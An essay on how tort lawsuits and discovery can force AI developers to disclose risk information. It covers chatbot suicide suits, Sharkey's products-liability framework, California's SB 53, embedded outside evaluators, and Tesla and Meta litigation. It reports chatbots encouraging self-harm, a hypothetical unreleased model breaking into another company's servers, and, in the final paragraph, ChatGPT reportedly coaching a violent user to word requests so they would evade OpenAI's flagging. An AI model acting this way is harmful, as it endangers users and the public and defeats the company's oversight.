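# Lawsuits as a way to bring out what AI companies know about risk

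## How a lawsuit can bring out what a company knows

Tort is the civil law under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Its defenders usually say that it compensates injured people and deters carelessness. Some legal scholars say that the threat of a suit also pushes companies to study their products, and that the suit itself brings out what they already know. These scholars call a legal rule "information-forcing" when it leads a party to produce or reveal information that it otherwise would not.

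The idea is relevant to AI because families have begun to sue chatbot makers over suicides, and the companies hold much of the evidence about how their chatbots behave and what they saw in testing. A government could demand such evidence before harm occurs (ex ante), through approvals and required disclosures, whereas lawsuits work after someone has been harmed (ex post).

Some scholars doubt that lawsuits work well. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) examined products liability, the part of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. They weighed three benefits (safer products, prices that reflect risk, and compensation for victims) and found each weaker than it looks. If suits also bring out facts that nobody outside the company could otherwise get, that benefit should be counted too.

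### What the injured person has to prove

If a chatbot talks for months with a distressed user and encourages self-harm, the user's family could plead the case in several ways. Their choice affects how much the company's knowledge matters.

In a negligence claim, the family argues that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. They might say that a careful developer would have tested how the chatbot behaves over long conversations, or would have acted on complaints from earlier users. Under strict liability, the family would have to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

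Products liability covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the company's own design, for example if the developer built a filter to catch talk of suicide but it failed to load for this user. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. Here the family would argue that the company trained the chatbot to agree with users and keep them talking, when it could have built one that breaks off and directs the person to help. In a failure-to-warn claim, the family would argue that the company did not tell users or their parents of a risk it knew of or should have known of.

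In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, allege design defect and failure to warn, each once in strict liability and once in negligence. *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 complaint in the same San Francisco court, lists the same four counts. A manufacturing defect claim would have fit poorly with the Raines' allegation, reported by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed".

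For design defects, strict liability is closer to negligence than the names suggest. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, traces this to the 1998 Third Restatement, a guide for judges from the American Law Institute that carries great weight in US courts. Under the Restatement, judges weigh a design's risks against its utility, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. California also recognises a test based on what consumers expect of a product. But Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) note that the state's Supreme Court requires the risk-utility test wherever a jury needs experts to judge the defect, and a dispute over how a company trained a language model almost certainly needs experts. Such a case will depend on how large the risk was and what a safer design would have cost, and the company probably has the best records of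 both.

A failure-to-warn claim makes the company's knowledge part of the case. That knowledge can also increase the damages. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on chatbot lawsuits, cites product cases in which courts awarded punitive damages because the defendant knew of a danger and did not warn users. Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to look for internal memos in which employees warned of the danger.

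In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a change that would make that search less necessary. Courts would add to negligence law a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in products liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the exact flaw. This would help victims who cannot examine how a model works. But fewer of them might then need to look for the flaw, so lawsuits could compensate people more easily while bringing out less of what companies know.

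### Who learns what, stage by stage

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and Google went far enough to illustrate the process. Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, Character Technologies' chatbot app.

A lawsuit opens with a **complaint**, a public document that sets out the plaintiff's version of the facts and her legal claims. Garcia could describe her son's messages, his journal and his therapist's diagnosis in detail, but she knew less about the companies. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) summarises her allegations. She alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety and fairness policies in refusing to release an earlier chatbot by the two engineers who went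 on to found Character Technologies. She also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, but she could allege this only "on information and belief", the phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. At this stage, regulators and the public can read only what the plaintiff alleges.

The defendant usually answers with a **motion to dismiss**, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone examines evidence. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The ruling may clarify the law, but this stage reveals no new facts about the product. The defendants in *Garcia* argued chiefly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims and that Character.AI was not a product at all. In May 2025 Judge Conway let much of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI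 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

This stage is a problem for the idea that lawsuits force out information, because a plaintiff needs facts to get past it and can get many of them only afterward. Garcia had the conversations, but someone turned down for a loan by a model they never saw might have nothing comparable to plead.

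A lawsuit that gets past the gate enters **discovery**, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff might ask for safety tests, conversations that the company's own systems flagged, staff messages about a launch date, and designs that the company considered and rejected. In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) likens this power to an agency's subpoena power, although he is writing mainly about private suits that enforce statutes. Both powers compel disclosure, but an agency that subpoenas a company's safety tests receives them itself, whereas discovery delivers them to the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses.

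Evidence that a company hands over in a lawsuit often goes no further than the opposing side, because the judge signs a **protective order**, which limits who may see or use it. Lawyers may then know of a danger that they cannot report to the regulator responsible for it. *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation that appeared in Claims Journal, describes thirty years of attempts in Congress to let litigants share health and safety evidence with regulators despite such orders. The bills stalled. Business groups opposed them, arguing that they would make civil litigation more costly and burdensome.

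The court, and possibly the public, sees the evidence when a party attaches it to a **public filing**, such as a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. Companies can ask the judge to seal a filed document, which keeps it out of the public record, and parties in AI suits have fought over sealing. Judges are supposed to check that secrecy is justified, but Judge Richard Story, speaking for the federal judiciary at a 2019 congressional hearing, conceded that they sometimes fail to.

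A trial would put documents and witnesses in open court, but the parties most often settle first. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. None of the court papers gave the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The same month, Snap and then TikTok settled a suit over social media addiction shortly before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube to face trial. Those terms were not disclosed either, as the Associated Press reported in *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over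 Youth Addiction* (2026).

So the group that learns most from a suit is small, and a company can pay to keep it small. Garcia's (2025) written testimony to the US Senate gives some idea of the result. She submitted it four months after Judge Conway's ruling, and her sources included a podcast interview with the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer and the public court filings, neither of which required discovery.

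### Wagner's argument

Still, lawsuits have sometimes brought out information that regulators did not have. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, used this point to defend tort law in *When All Else Fails* (2006). Wagner argued that litigation is sometimes the only way to encourage product safety, at least where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge it. This was a response to the prevailing view that regulators are better than courts at keeping risky products safe, and to critics such as Richard Epstein, who had attacked "regulation by litigation" as a poor substitute for actual regulation.

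An agency can act only on what it knows, and for many products the manufacturer knows the most. Wagner (2004) explains in *Commons Ignorance* that a manufacturer knows what went into the product, often sees the first bad effects, and has the expertise to tell where further problems might lie. If the manufacturer keeps quiet, the agency may not know what to ask, but a plaintiff whose lawsuit reaches discovery can demand the company's files.

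Her most striking example is tobacco. The industry's internal papers suggest that cigarette companies had learned to make nicotine more potent by adding traces of ammonia, which frees more of it during smoking. The companies' nicotine research was far ahead of anyone else's. Government and independent scientists had not managed to characterise nicotine's addictiveness reliably, and were in no position to guess that a manufacturer might be adjusting it with ammonia. Regulators therefore had no idea that the companies controlled the dose.

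The example supports Wagner, with two reservations. First, part of the account comes from a deposition (testimony under oath) by Jeffrey Wigand, a whistleblower from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, so it depended on an insider willing to talk as well as a legal process. Second, the Food and Drug Administration had no secure authority over cigarettes until Congress granted it in 2009, so the example compares courts with an agency whose power to regulate them was limited.

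Wagner also discusses a tampon case that allows a fairer comparison between lawsuits and agencies, because in that case an agency did ask for information. In 1980 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, linked an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome to tampon use and requested safety research from the manufacturers. It received almost nothing. A lawsuit later brought out information that the CDC's request had not, which fits the pattern Wagner describes. The plaintiffs established that Johnson & Johnson had received 150 complaints "of a more serious nature" about its tampons between 1975 and 1980.

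But the plaintiffs also established that, up to the trial, Johnson & Johnson had run no studies on whether tampons were connected with vaginal infection, so there was no hidden research to find. Litigation brought out the warning signs the company had received, but the CDC had already worked out the cause on its own, in a second study that took three to four weeks.

### Extracting knowledge and producing it

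The tampon case shows the difference between two effects that are both called information-forcing. A legal rule can extract knowledge that a company already has, or it can induce the company to learn more by testing a product before release and monitoring it afterwards. Writers on the subject move easily between the two. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group to which Wagner belongs, credits tort law both with giving manufacturers "a continuous incentive to be vigilant about product risks" and with uncovering information that prompts regulation. Sharkey (2024), who proposes a products liability framework for AI, writes of an "information-production" role.

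Extraction and production need different kinds of evidence. One document that came out in a lawsuit and that outsiders did not have is enough to show extraction. Production is a claim about what companies do when they expect that someone might sue, including companies that nobody ever sues. Showing it requires evidence that firms facing liability tested more than similar firms that did not face it, or more than they themselves had before. Internal studies alone cannot settle this, because companies run studies for many reasons. The tobacco companies' nicotine research, for example, had an obvious commercial use, so the fact that plaintiffs could later read about it does not show that fear of lawsuits prompted it.

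A company can also produce information about risk without anyone outside learning it. A developer that fears liability might test its chatbot heavily, fix the problems it finds and never end up in court. Its users would be safer, but regulators would not learn what the tests found.

The two effects can work against each other. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner distinguishes a company that has information from one that merely has the easiest access to it. The difference matters in law, she notes, because whatever is "in the files" is open to discovery. This gives a company a reason to put little in its files, which is the starting point of her work on corporate ignorance. It may also give a company a reason to destroy documents already there. In litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, a Kansas court cited evidence that the manufacturer had "consigned hundreds of documents to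 the furnace".

Tort law can hold a company liable for a risk it "should have known" about, even if it never looked. In *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, decided in New York in 1982, a jury held the maker of DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, at fault for selling it without first testing it on pregnant mice. The jury found that such tests would have shown that the drug could cause cancer. A verdict like that shows other manufacturers that they can be held liable for not testing, though they may not respond by testing. The plaintiff still had to show what the missing tests would have found, which is much easier once someone else has done the research.

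The same difficulty would arise with a chatbot. Through discovery, a plaintiff can obtain any measurements the developer has made of how often its model encourages self-harm in long conversations. If the developer never measured this, the plaintiff can prove that it didn't, but discovery does not ordinarily require a company to run the experiment.

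## Sharkey's case for products liability while AI rules are still being made

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, hopes the threat of lawsuits will make companies run tests that they can't be ordered to run in discovery. She made this argument first in a law journal essay, *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), and then in an article for the legal site Lawfare, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She wants liability to work alongside regulation and help regulators learn enough to write good rules.

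### Learning before the rules are written

Regulators believe that AI could do serious harm, but they don't know how much, or which precautions would be worth taking. Sharkey quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who said that large language models had to be regulated and that the leading companies wanted this, but that even they "don't really have good suggestions now on how to do it". An agency that writes detailed rules now may get them wrong, but if it waits, the public faces the risks without any rules.

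Sharkey proposes that tort law cover this "transitional period". Lawsuits by injured people draw attention to the risks, and the prospect of more suits gives companies a reason to study their products and try precautions. Once it is clear which precautions work, a regulator can require everyone to take them.

Her historical example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil and gas. When the technique was new, nobody knew how badly it might contaminate groundwater or harm people's health. Sharkey argues that it was nearly impossible to write ideal rules in advance, and that hasty ones might have held back the technology or created lasting bad incentives. She also reports a comment by Thomas Merrill, a law professor who has written on fracking, that worries about the risks stopped Europe from pursuing it, while the United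 States went ahead and many of those risks never materialised.

The fracking example helps explain why a regulator might wait. It is less useful for showing what lawsuits add, because Sharkey names no suit that revealed a fact regulators lacked. The United States may have learned simply by drilling that some of the fears were exaggerated.

Sharkey doesn't want the wait for AI rules to last too long. She cites 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to consumers. The FDA didn't tell the company that its tests needed approval until 2010, and in 2013 it ordered the company to stop selling them. In the meantime, 23andMe built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an advantage over later competitors.

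Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed Sharkey's essay for Jotwell, calls the proposal a useful stopgap but worries that developers will take it as permission to "break things and pay damages later". Ajunwa also doubts that products liability can compensate people for harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. If victims can't recover damages for such harms, few will sue, and regulators will learn little about those harms from lawsuits.

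### The drug model

Sharkey uses prescription drugs as the model for combining lawsuits with regulation. Before selling a drug, the manufacturer must run three phases of clinical trials and give the results to the FDA, which reviews the drug's safety and effectiveness. This forces the manufacturer to produce a lot of information without any lawsuit. But trial participants are far fewer than the eventual patients and often differ from them. In 2015, for example, the FDA adopted a plan to make drug trials more diverse, but researchers later found that it had not improved the representation of Black patients. Some side effects therefore appear only after doctors have prescribed the drug widely.

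Suppose a drug's manufacturer starts to receive reports of liver damage two years after the drug is approved. Federal law requires the manufacturer to revise the label once there is reasonable evidence of a link to a serious hazard. It can take the reports to the FDA, which can consider a new warning. If the manufacturer does nothing, injured patients can sue it for failure to warn. Sharkey expects the threat of a suit to push manufacturers towards reporting. She quotes the Supreme Court, which noted that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers have better access to information about them. The Court said tort suits uncover unknown hazards and encourage manufacturers to disclose risks promptly.

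On this account, the threat of lawsuits leads companies to keep monitoring their drugs and to report what they find. The evidence that it leads them to monitor is weak, however. Federal law already requires drug makers to monitor their products, so their monitoring doesn't show how much they do because they fear lawsuits.

Sharkey also cites the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations. Google's lawyer said she was worried about products liability claims over the company's design choices, not about defamation claims. So at least one large technology company takes products liability suits seriously, but we can't tell from the remark whether the company tests more as a result.

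### Exchanging evidence for protection

A manufacturer facing a state tort claim over an FDA-approved product can argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces the claim. If approval blocked every later suit, manufacturers would have less reason to report new risks, but if it blocked none, juries could second-guess a judgment the FDA had already made on the same evidence.

Sharkey proposes an "agency reference" model, in which the court checks what evidence of risk the FDA has already considered. A claim proceeds if it rests on evidence the agency has not considered, but federal law preempts a claim that would only have a jury reweigh the evidence the agency has.

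In the liver example, suppose the manufacturer sent the reports to the FDA, which decided no new warning was needed. A patient whose case relied on those reports would lose. If the manufacturer had kept the reports to itself, the case could go ahead. A manufacturer can therefore protect itself by handing over its evidence, including clinical studies and reports of side effects.

This is probably the most promising part of Sharkey's framework as a way to force out information. The evidence goes straight to the regulator, with no protective order blocking it, and companies have something to gain by reporting. But a company that has found a danger nobody else suspects may still prefer to stay silent if it thinks no plaintiff will ever find the evidence.

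A medical device maker's protection from liability already depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. The governing statute expressly preempts some state claims about devices, though not about drugs. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that most products liability claims are preempted if the device went through full premarket approval, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective. Claims survive if the FDA only checked that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Sharkey emphasises that full approval takes the agency about 1,200 hours on average, while the lighter review takes about 20.

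AI software that looks for tumours in chest scans might miss more of them when the scans come from older machines. An injured patient could sue if the FDA had cleared the software through the 20-hour review. It is less clear whether the patient could sue if the software had full approval. The logic of the agency reference model suggests that the claim should proceed if the FDA never considered evidence about older machines. Yet when Sharkey applies the model to AI devices, she writes that full approval would preempt products liability claims, and she doesn't mention an exception for new evidence. Such an exception would matter a lot for software that changes after approval.

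The FDA is making such changes easier. Under a plan it outlined in April 2023, a manufacturer can describe planned changes and assess their risks and benefits in advance, then make them without a new submission each time. Sharkey takes this as a sign that the FDA is moving towards lighter review, which should leave "ample room" for lawsuits. But none of the 692 AI devices the agency had authorised by October 2023 used a large language model, so it had little experience with anything like a chatbot.

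### From medical devices to chatbots

Chatbots don't fit the model as well. No federal approval shields a chatbot maker from state tort suits, so the maker can't earn protection by reporting what it finds. The remaining incentive to report is the threat of liability, and Sharkey draws on several existing doctrines to show that courts could apply liability to AI.

Under the Third Restatement, a seller may have a duty to warn customers about a substantial risk that it learns of, or reasonably should have learned of, after a sale. Sharkey concludes that developers can't just "red-team" a model before release (have testers attack it to find weaknesses), write up the results and then ignore what happens to users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommends continuous monitoring of AI systems in use, and Sharkey thinks products liability could force companies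 to do it.

Another doctrine concerns harm that someone else helped to cause. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold equipment such as turbines without asbestos, and other companies' asbestos parts were added later. Workers exposed to the asbestos sued the original manufacturers for failing to warn them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn, since they would often be better placed to do so than the parts makers. The dissenters thought the parts makers were better placed. Both sides were looking for what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

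Sharkey wants courts to ask the same question about AI developers and users. A court could then assign liability without working out exactly how a model produced a harmful output. She suggests, for example, that the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining it on child sexual abuse material. The comparison with *DeVries* is loose, however. The Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, whereas an image generator doesn't need abusive material to work.

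Products liability also requires a product, which courts have traditionally taken to mean something tangible. When readers relied on a mushroom guide and became severely ill, one appeals court held that the ideas in the guide were not a product. Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey would ask whether the developer mass-produces the system and so exposes many people to the same risk. ChatGPT would qualify, because every user starts with the same underlying system. An AI agent adapted to one law firm's documents would look more like a service.

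Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for some of Megan Garcia's claims, but a California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products, partly because users' experiences of them differ. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, is meant to remove this uncertainty state by state. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal products liability claim against AI developers, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's page *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

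Sharkey described the social media cases as trial runs for AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reads the verdicts in two recent social media trials as a sign that US tort law is expanding, and not only for social media companies.

If AI companies face more liability, they may want insurance, which Sharkey sees as another source of information about risk. An insurer that covers many AI developers could compare their losses, work out which precautions help, and advise its customers accordingly. Some of this knowledge would spread without a trial. There are early signs of a market. Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI software that detects an eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and covers doctors who use its devices. Sharkey says it remains to be seen whether a broader market will emerge.

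### Which kind of lawsuit brings out more

Although Sharkey calls products liability "information-forcing", neither of her 2024 pieces discusses discovery. She says lawsuits bring new risks to light, but she puts more weight on the fear of being sued, which leads companies to monitor and report. Her framework therefore leaves open whether products liability is the best choice for getting information out of a company once a suit has begun.

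Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), argue that negligence suits reveal more than strict liability suits. Under strict liability, a patient injured in surgery would only have to show that the operation caused the harm. Under negligence, the patient also has to show that the surgeon fell below accepted standards. The patient's lawyers will therefore ask what the surgeon knew, whether the equipment was up to date and how other surgeons would have operated, and the surgeon will find it harder to refuse these requests as irrelevant.

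The answers help outsiders judge whether the harm is likely to happen again. Jacob and Shapira cite a study of plane crashes, which found that airlines' share prices fell when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed a problem such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed the weather or airport ground crew.

Jacob and Shapira also note that some physicians' organisations have lobbied for strict liability, even though it would make doctors easier to sue successfully. They infer that doctors fear harm to their reputations more than paying damages, which insurance usually covers. The lobbying is some evidence for this, but doctors might also dislike the stress of being accused of negligence, regardless of what the public learns.

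For new technologies, Jacob and Shapira use the example of a Tesla that crashed in 2016 while on Autopilot, killing the driver. News reports at first blamed the car. Seven months later, a federal investigation found no defect in its collision avoidance system and attributed the crash to the driver. Coverage then became much more favourable to Tesla. Jacob and Shapira conclude that early self-driving cars need inquiries into fault, and therefore negligence rules. But a regulator investigated this crash without a lawsuit. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators won't have the resources to investigate every crash as self-driving cars become common.

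Jacob and Shapira's argument weakens Sharkey's proposal less than it first seems to. They say that what matters is which questions decide a case, whatever the law calls the claim, and that design-defect and failure-to-warn claims also involve examining the manufacturer's fault. Their example is lawsuits over dangerous cribs and car seats, which settled only after producing depositions and documents that the *Chicago Tribune* used to expose the defects.

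Sharkey makes a similar point in reply to Ryan Abbott, a law professor who would judge autonomous computers by the negligence standard for a reasonable person. Abbott fears that strict liability would discourage valuable innovation. Sharkey answers that the usual test for a design defect already resembles negligence.

Another law professor, Bryan Choi, prefers professional malpractice rules. Choi argues that products liability treats an AI system as an object and plays down the human work behind it. Sharkey replies that plaintiffs could use developers' choices as evidence, including how they cleaned the training data and tested the model. If so, plaintiffs' lawyers could demand records of those choices in discovery. But in her Lawfare article, Sharkey recommends products liability partly because it focuses on defects in the product "rather than on the often-opaque practices of AI developers".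 If courts followed that advice closely, lawsuits might not bring those practices to light.

Plaintiffs often have reasons to look for fault even when they don't have to prove it. Jacob and Shapira point to punitive damages, which in product cases generally depend on something like conscious disregard for consumers' safety. Plaintiffs can also plead negligence and strict liability together, as the Raines did against OpenAI, and seek discovery on both. So for an ordinary chatbot injury, the choice between negligence and strict liability may make little difference to what the company has to hand over.

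The choice between negligence and products liability could matter more when a company has not released the AI system that causes the harm. Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence as the main basis for AI liability, lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of products liability. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, and the model breaks into another company's servers. The victim could claim negligence, but might struggle to identify a product that the developer had put on the market. If products liability were the victim's only claim, the case could fail before discovery, and the developer's records about the model would stay private.

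Other scholars want products liability to be stricter. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would ask whether a system's safeguards performed more dangerously than consumers would expect if adequately warned. A family could argue much of that case from the chatbot's conversations and warnings, and would rely less on the company's internal files.

Sharkey has since moved away from relying mainly on products liability. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that treating every form of AI as a product would usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting. Sharkey had already suggested in 2024 that custom-made AI might be a service, so this is not a complete reversal. The change could help with unreleased models, because negligence doesn't require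 a product.

Abraham and Sharkey also argue that victims can often win without anyone having to explain a model's internal workings, because courts can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective. Plaintiffs would still have reason to demand the company's test results and internal warnings. But a company could lose at trial without anyone finding out why its model behaved as it did.

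## The case that discovery reveals more than rules made in advance

A company's records may show what its staff knew about a model's behaviour and how they responded, even when nobody can explain why the model behaved that way. Disclosure rules made in advance can reveal some of this information, but the argument for lawsuits is that an opposing party can obtain more through discovery.

Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot company to describe how it tests for self-harm risks. The company's description can be accurate and still leave out an awkward fact. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand staff messages about those tests. If an engineer complained in one that a manager had cut the tests short, the lawyer can question both people under oath and then ask for any documents they mention. The lawyer didn't have to know about the shortened tests at the start, whereas someone writing a disclosure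 rule has to decide beforehand what companies should report.

The lawyer also has a financial reason to keep looking for evidence, since plaintiffs' lawyers in injury cases usually take a share of the damages. If the company withholds evidence, a judge can penalise it, in extreme cases by deciding the case against it. But judges limit discovery to material relevant to the claims and proportionate to the case, so a suit over a suicide won't give the plaintiff access to the company's files on cyberattacks.

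### What AI companies disclose without a lawsuit

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed those risks. They also have to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the public can't use a records request to obtain the reports they send to the state.

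Under SB 53, California receives information about unreleased models that an ordinary injury suit would rarely bring out. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a company wouldn't normally have to report that its chatbot had encouraged a teenager's suicide.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test leading models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders know neither the terms of the testing nor the results.

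Some outside evaluators now see much more than these laws require companies to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions.

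OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

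Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

A plaintiff's lawyer who questions an OpenAI engineer under oath needs no such confirmation. But evaluators can run their own tests on a model before it has hurt anyone, so they can produce new knowledge about risk as well as extract what the companies already know. They work at these companies by agreement, though, and a company that didn't like the results could offer less access next time. Ramakrishnan wants the law to empower government institutions or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate risks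 properly.

### What lawsuits have brought out

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest example involving an AI product. In April 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly punitive damages. Tesla has appealed.

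The plaintiffs and Tesla also fought over the car's crash data. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which draws on reporting by the news site Electrek and is very critical of Tesla, describes the dispute. The car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs it didn't have this data. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer and found a record that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla has denied hiding the data on purpose.

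The data came out because the plaintiffs had reason to doubt Tesla's answer and could pay experts to check it. The legal duty to hand over evidence was not enough. This supports the argument for relying on an opponent with a motive to investigate, but the discovery mostly concerned one crash. The federal road safety agency had already found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

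In another Florida suit, a family says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on the underside of its cars. The family has asked the judge to decide the case in its favour as a penalty, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

Car recalls offer evidence from more than one company. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied recalls that followed private lawsuits. They were four times larger than other recalls on average, and most involved more dangerous defects, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the right to sue. These figures don't show that the lawsuits caused the recalls. Lawyers prefer to sue over serious defects in many cars because those cases pay best, so recalls that follow lawsuits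 would tend to be larger even if the lawsuits revealed nothing.

Reynolds's case studies, which include the recalls of General Motors (GM) ignition switches and Takata airbags, are more persuasive. They describe defects whose existence or extent hadn't been known to manufacturers, regulators and the public. Nora Freeman Engstrom tells the GM story in a Jotwell review of Burch and Lahav's *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts* (2021). Lance Cooper, a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, uncovered a faulty switch in her 2005 Chevrolet. His engineer compared it with a newer switch and noticed that GM had changed the part without changing its number. Cooper's work eventually exposed a cover-up at GM and led to the recall of 8.7 million vehicles.

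The engineer's comparison was new research done by the plaintiff's side, so a lawsuit can produce knowledge even if the defendant runs no tests of its own. With a chatbot, the plaintiff's experts would need access to the model that caused the harm, which the company may have withdrawn by then. Zambrano claims more broadly that forced disclosure shapes the practices of whole industries. The recall figures can't establish this, because they don't show how car makers would have tested their cars if nobody could sue them.

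In the lawsuits over social media, plaintiffs used discovery to obtain internal documents about research that Meta had done and not published. In 2020, Meta and the research company Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to a plaintiffs' brief that became public in November 2025, Meta ended the project without publishing the findings, although an employee had said internally that the study showed a causal effect. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

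Discovery clearly brought something out here, but the basic finding was less secret than it sounds. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues published an experiment in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks and became slightly happier. The brief was more useful as evidence of what Meta knew than as evidence of the effect itself.

Suits over chatbots have revealed less so far. In February 2026, an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's ChatGPT logs sealed on 3 December and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.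 It is unclear from the coverage whether the plaintiffs got the logs through discovery.

Much of the story was already public. OpenAI had acknowledged that it banned the attacker's first account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that she later opened another. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published parts of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, had reviewed much of the chat history and spoken to people who knew about the matter. Follman reported that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to word violent requests so that OpenAI's systems would not flag them again.

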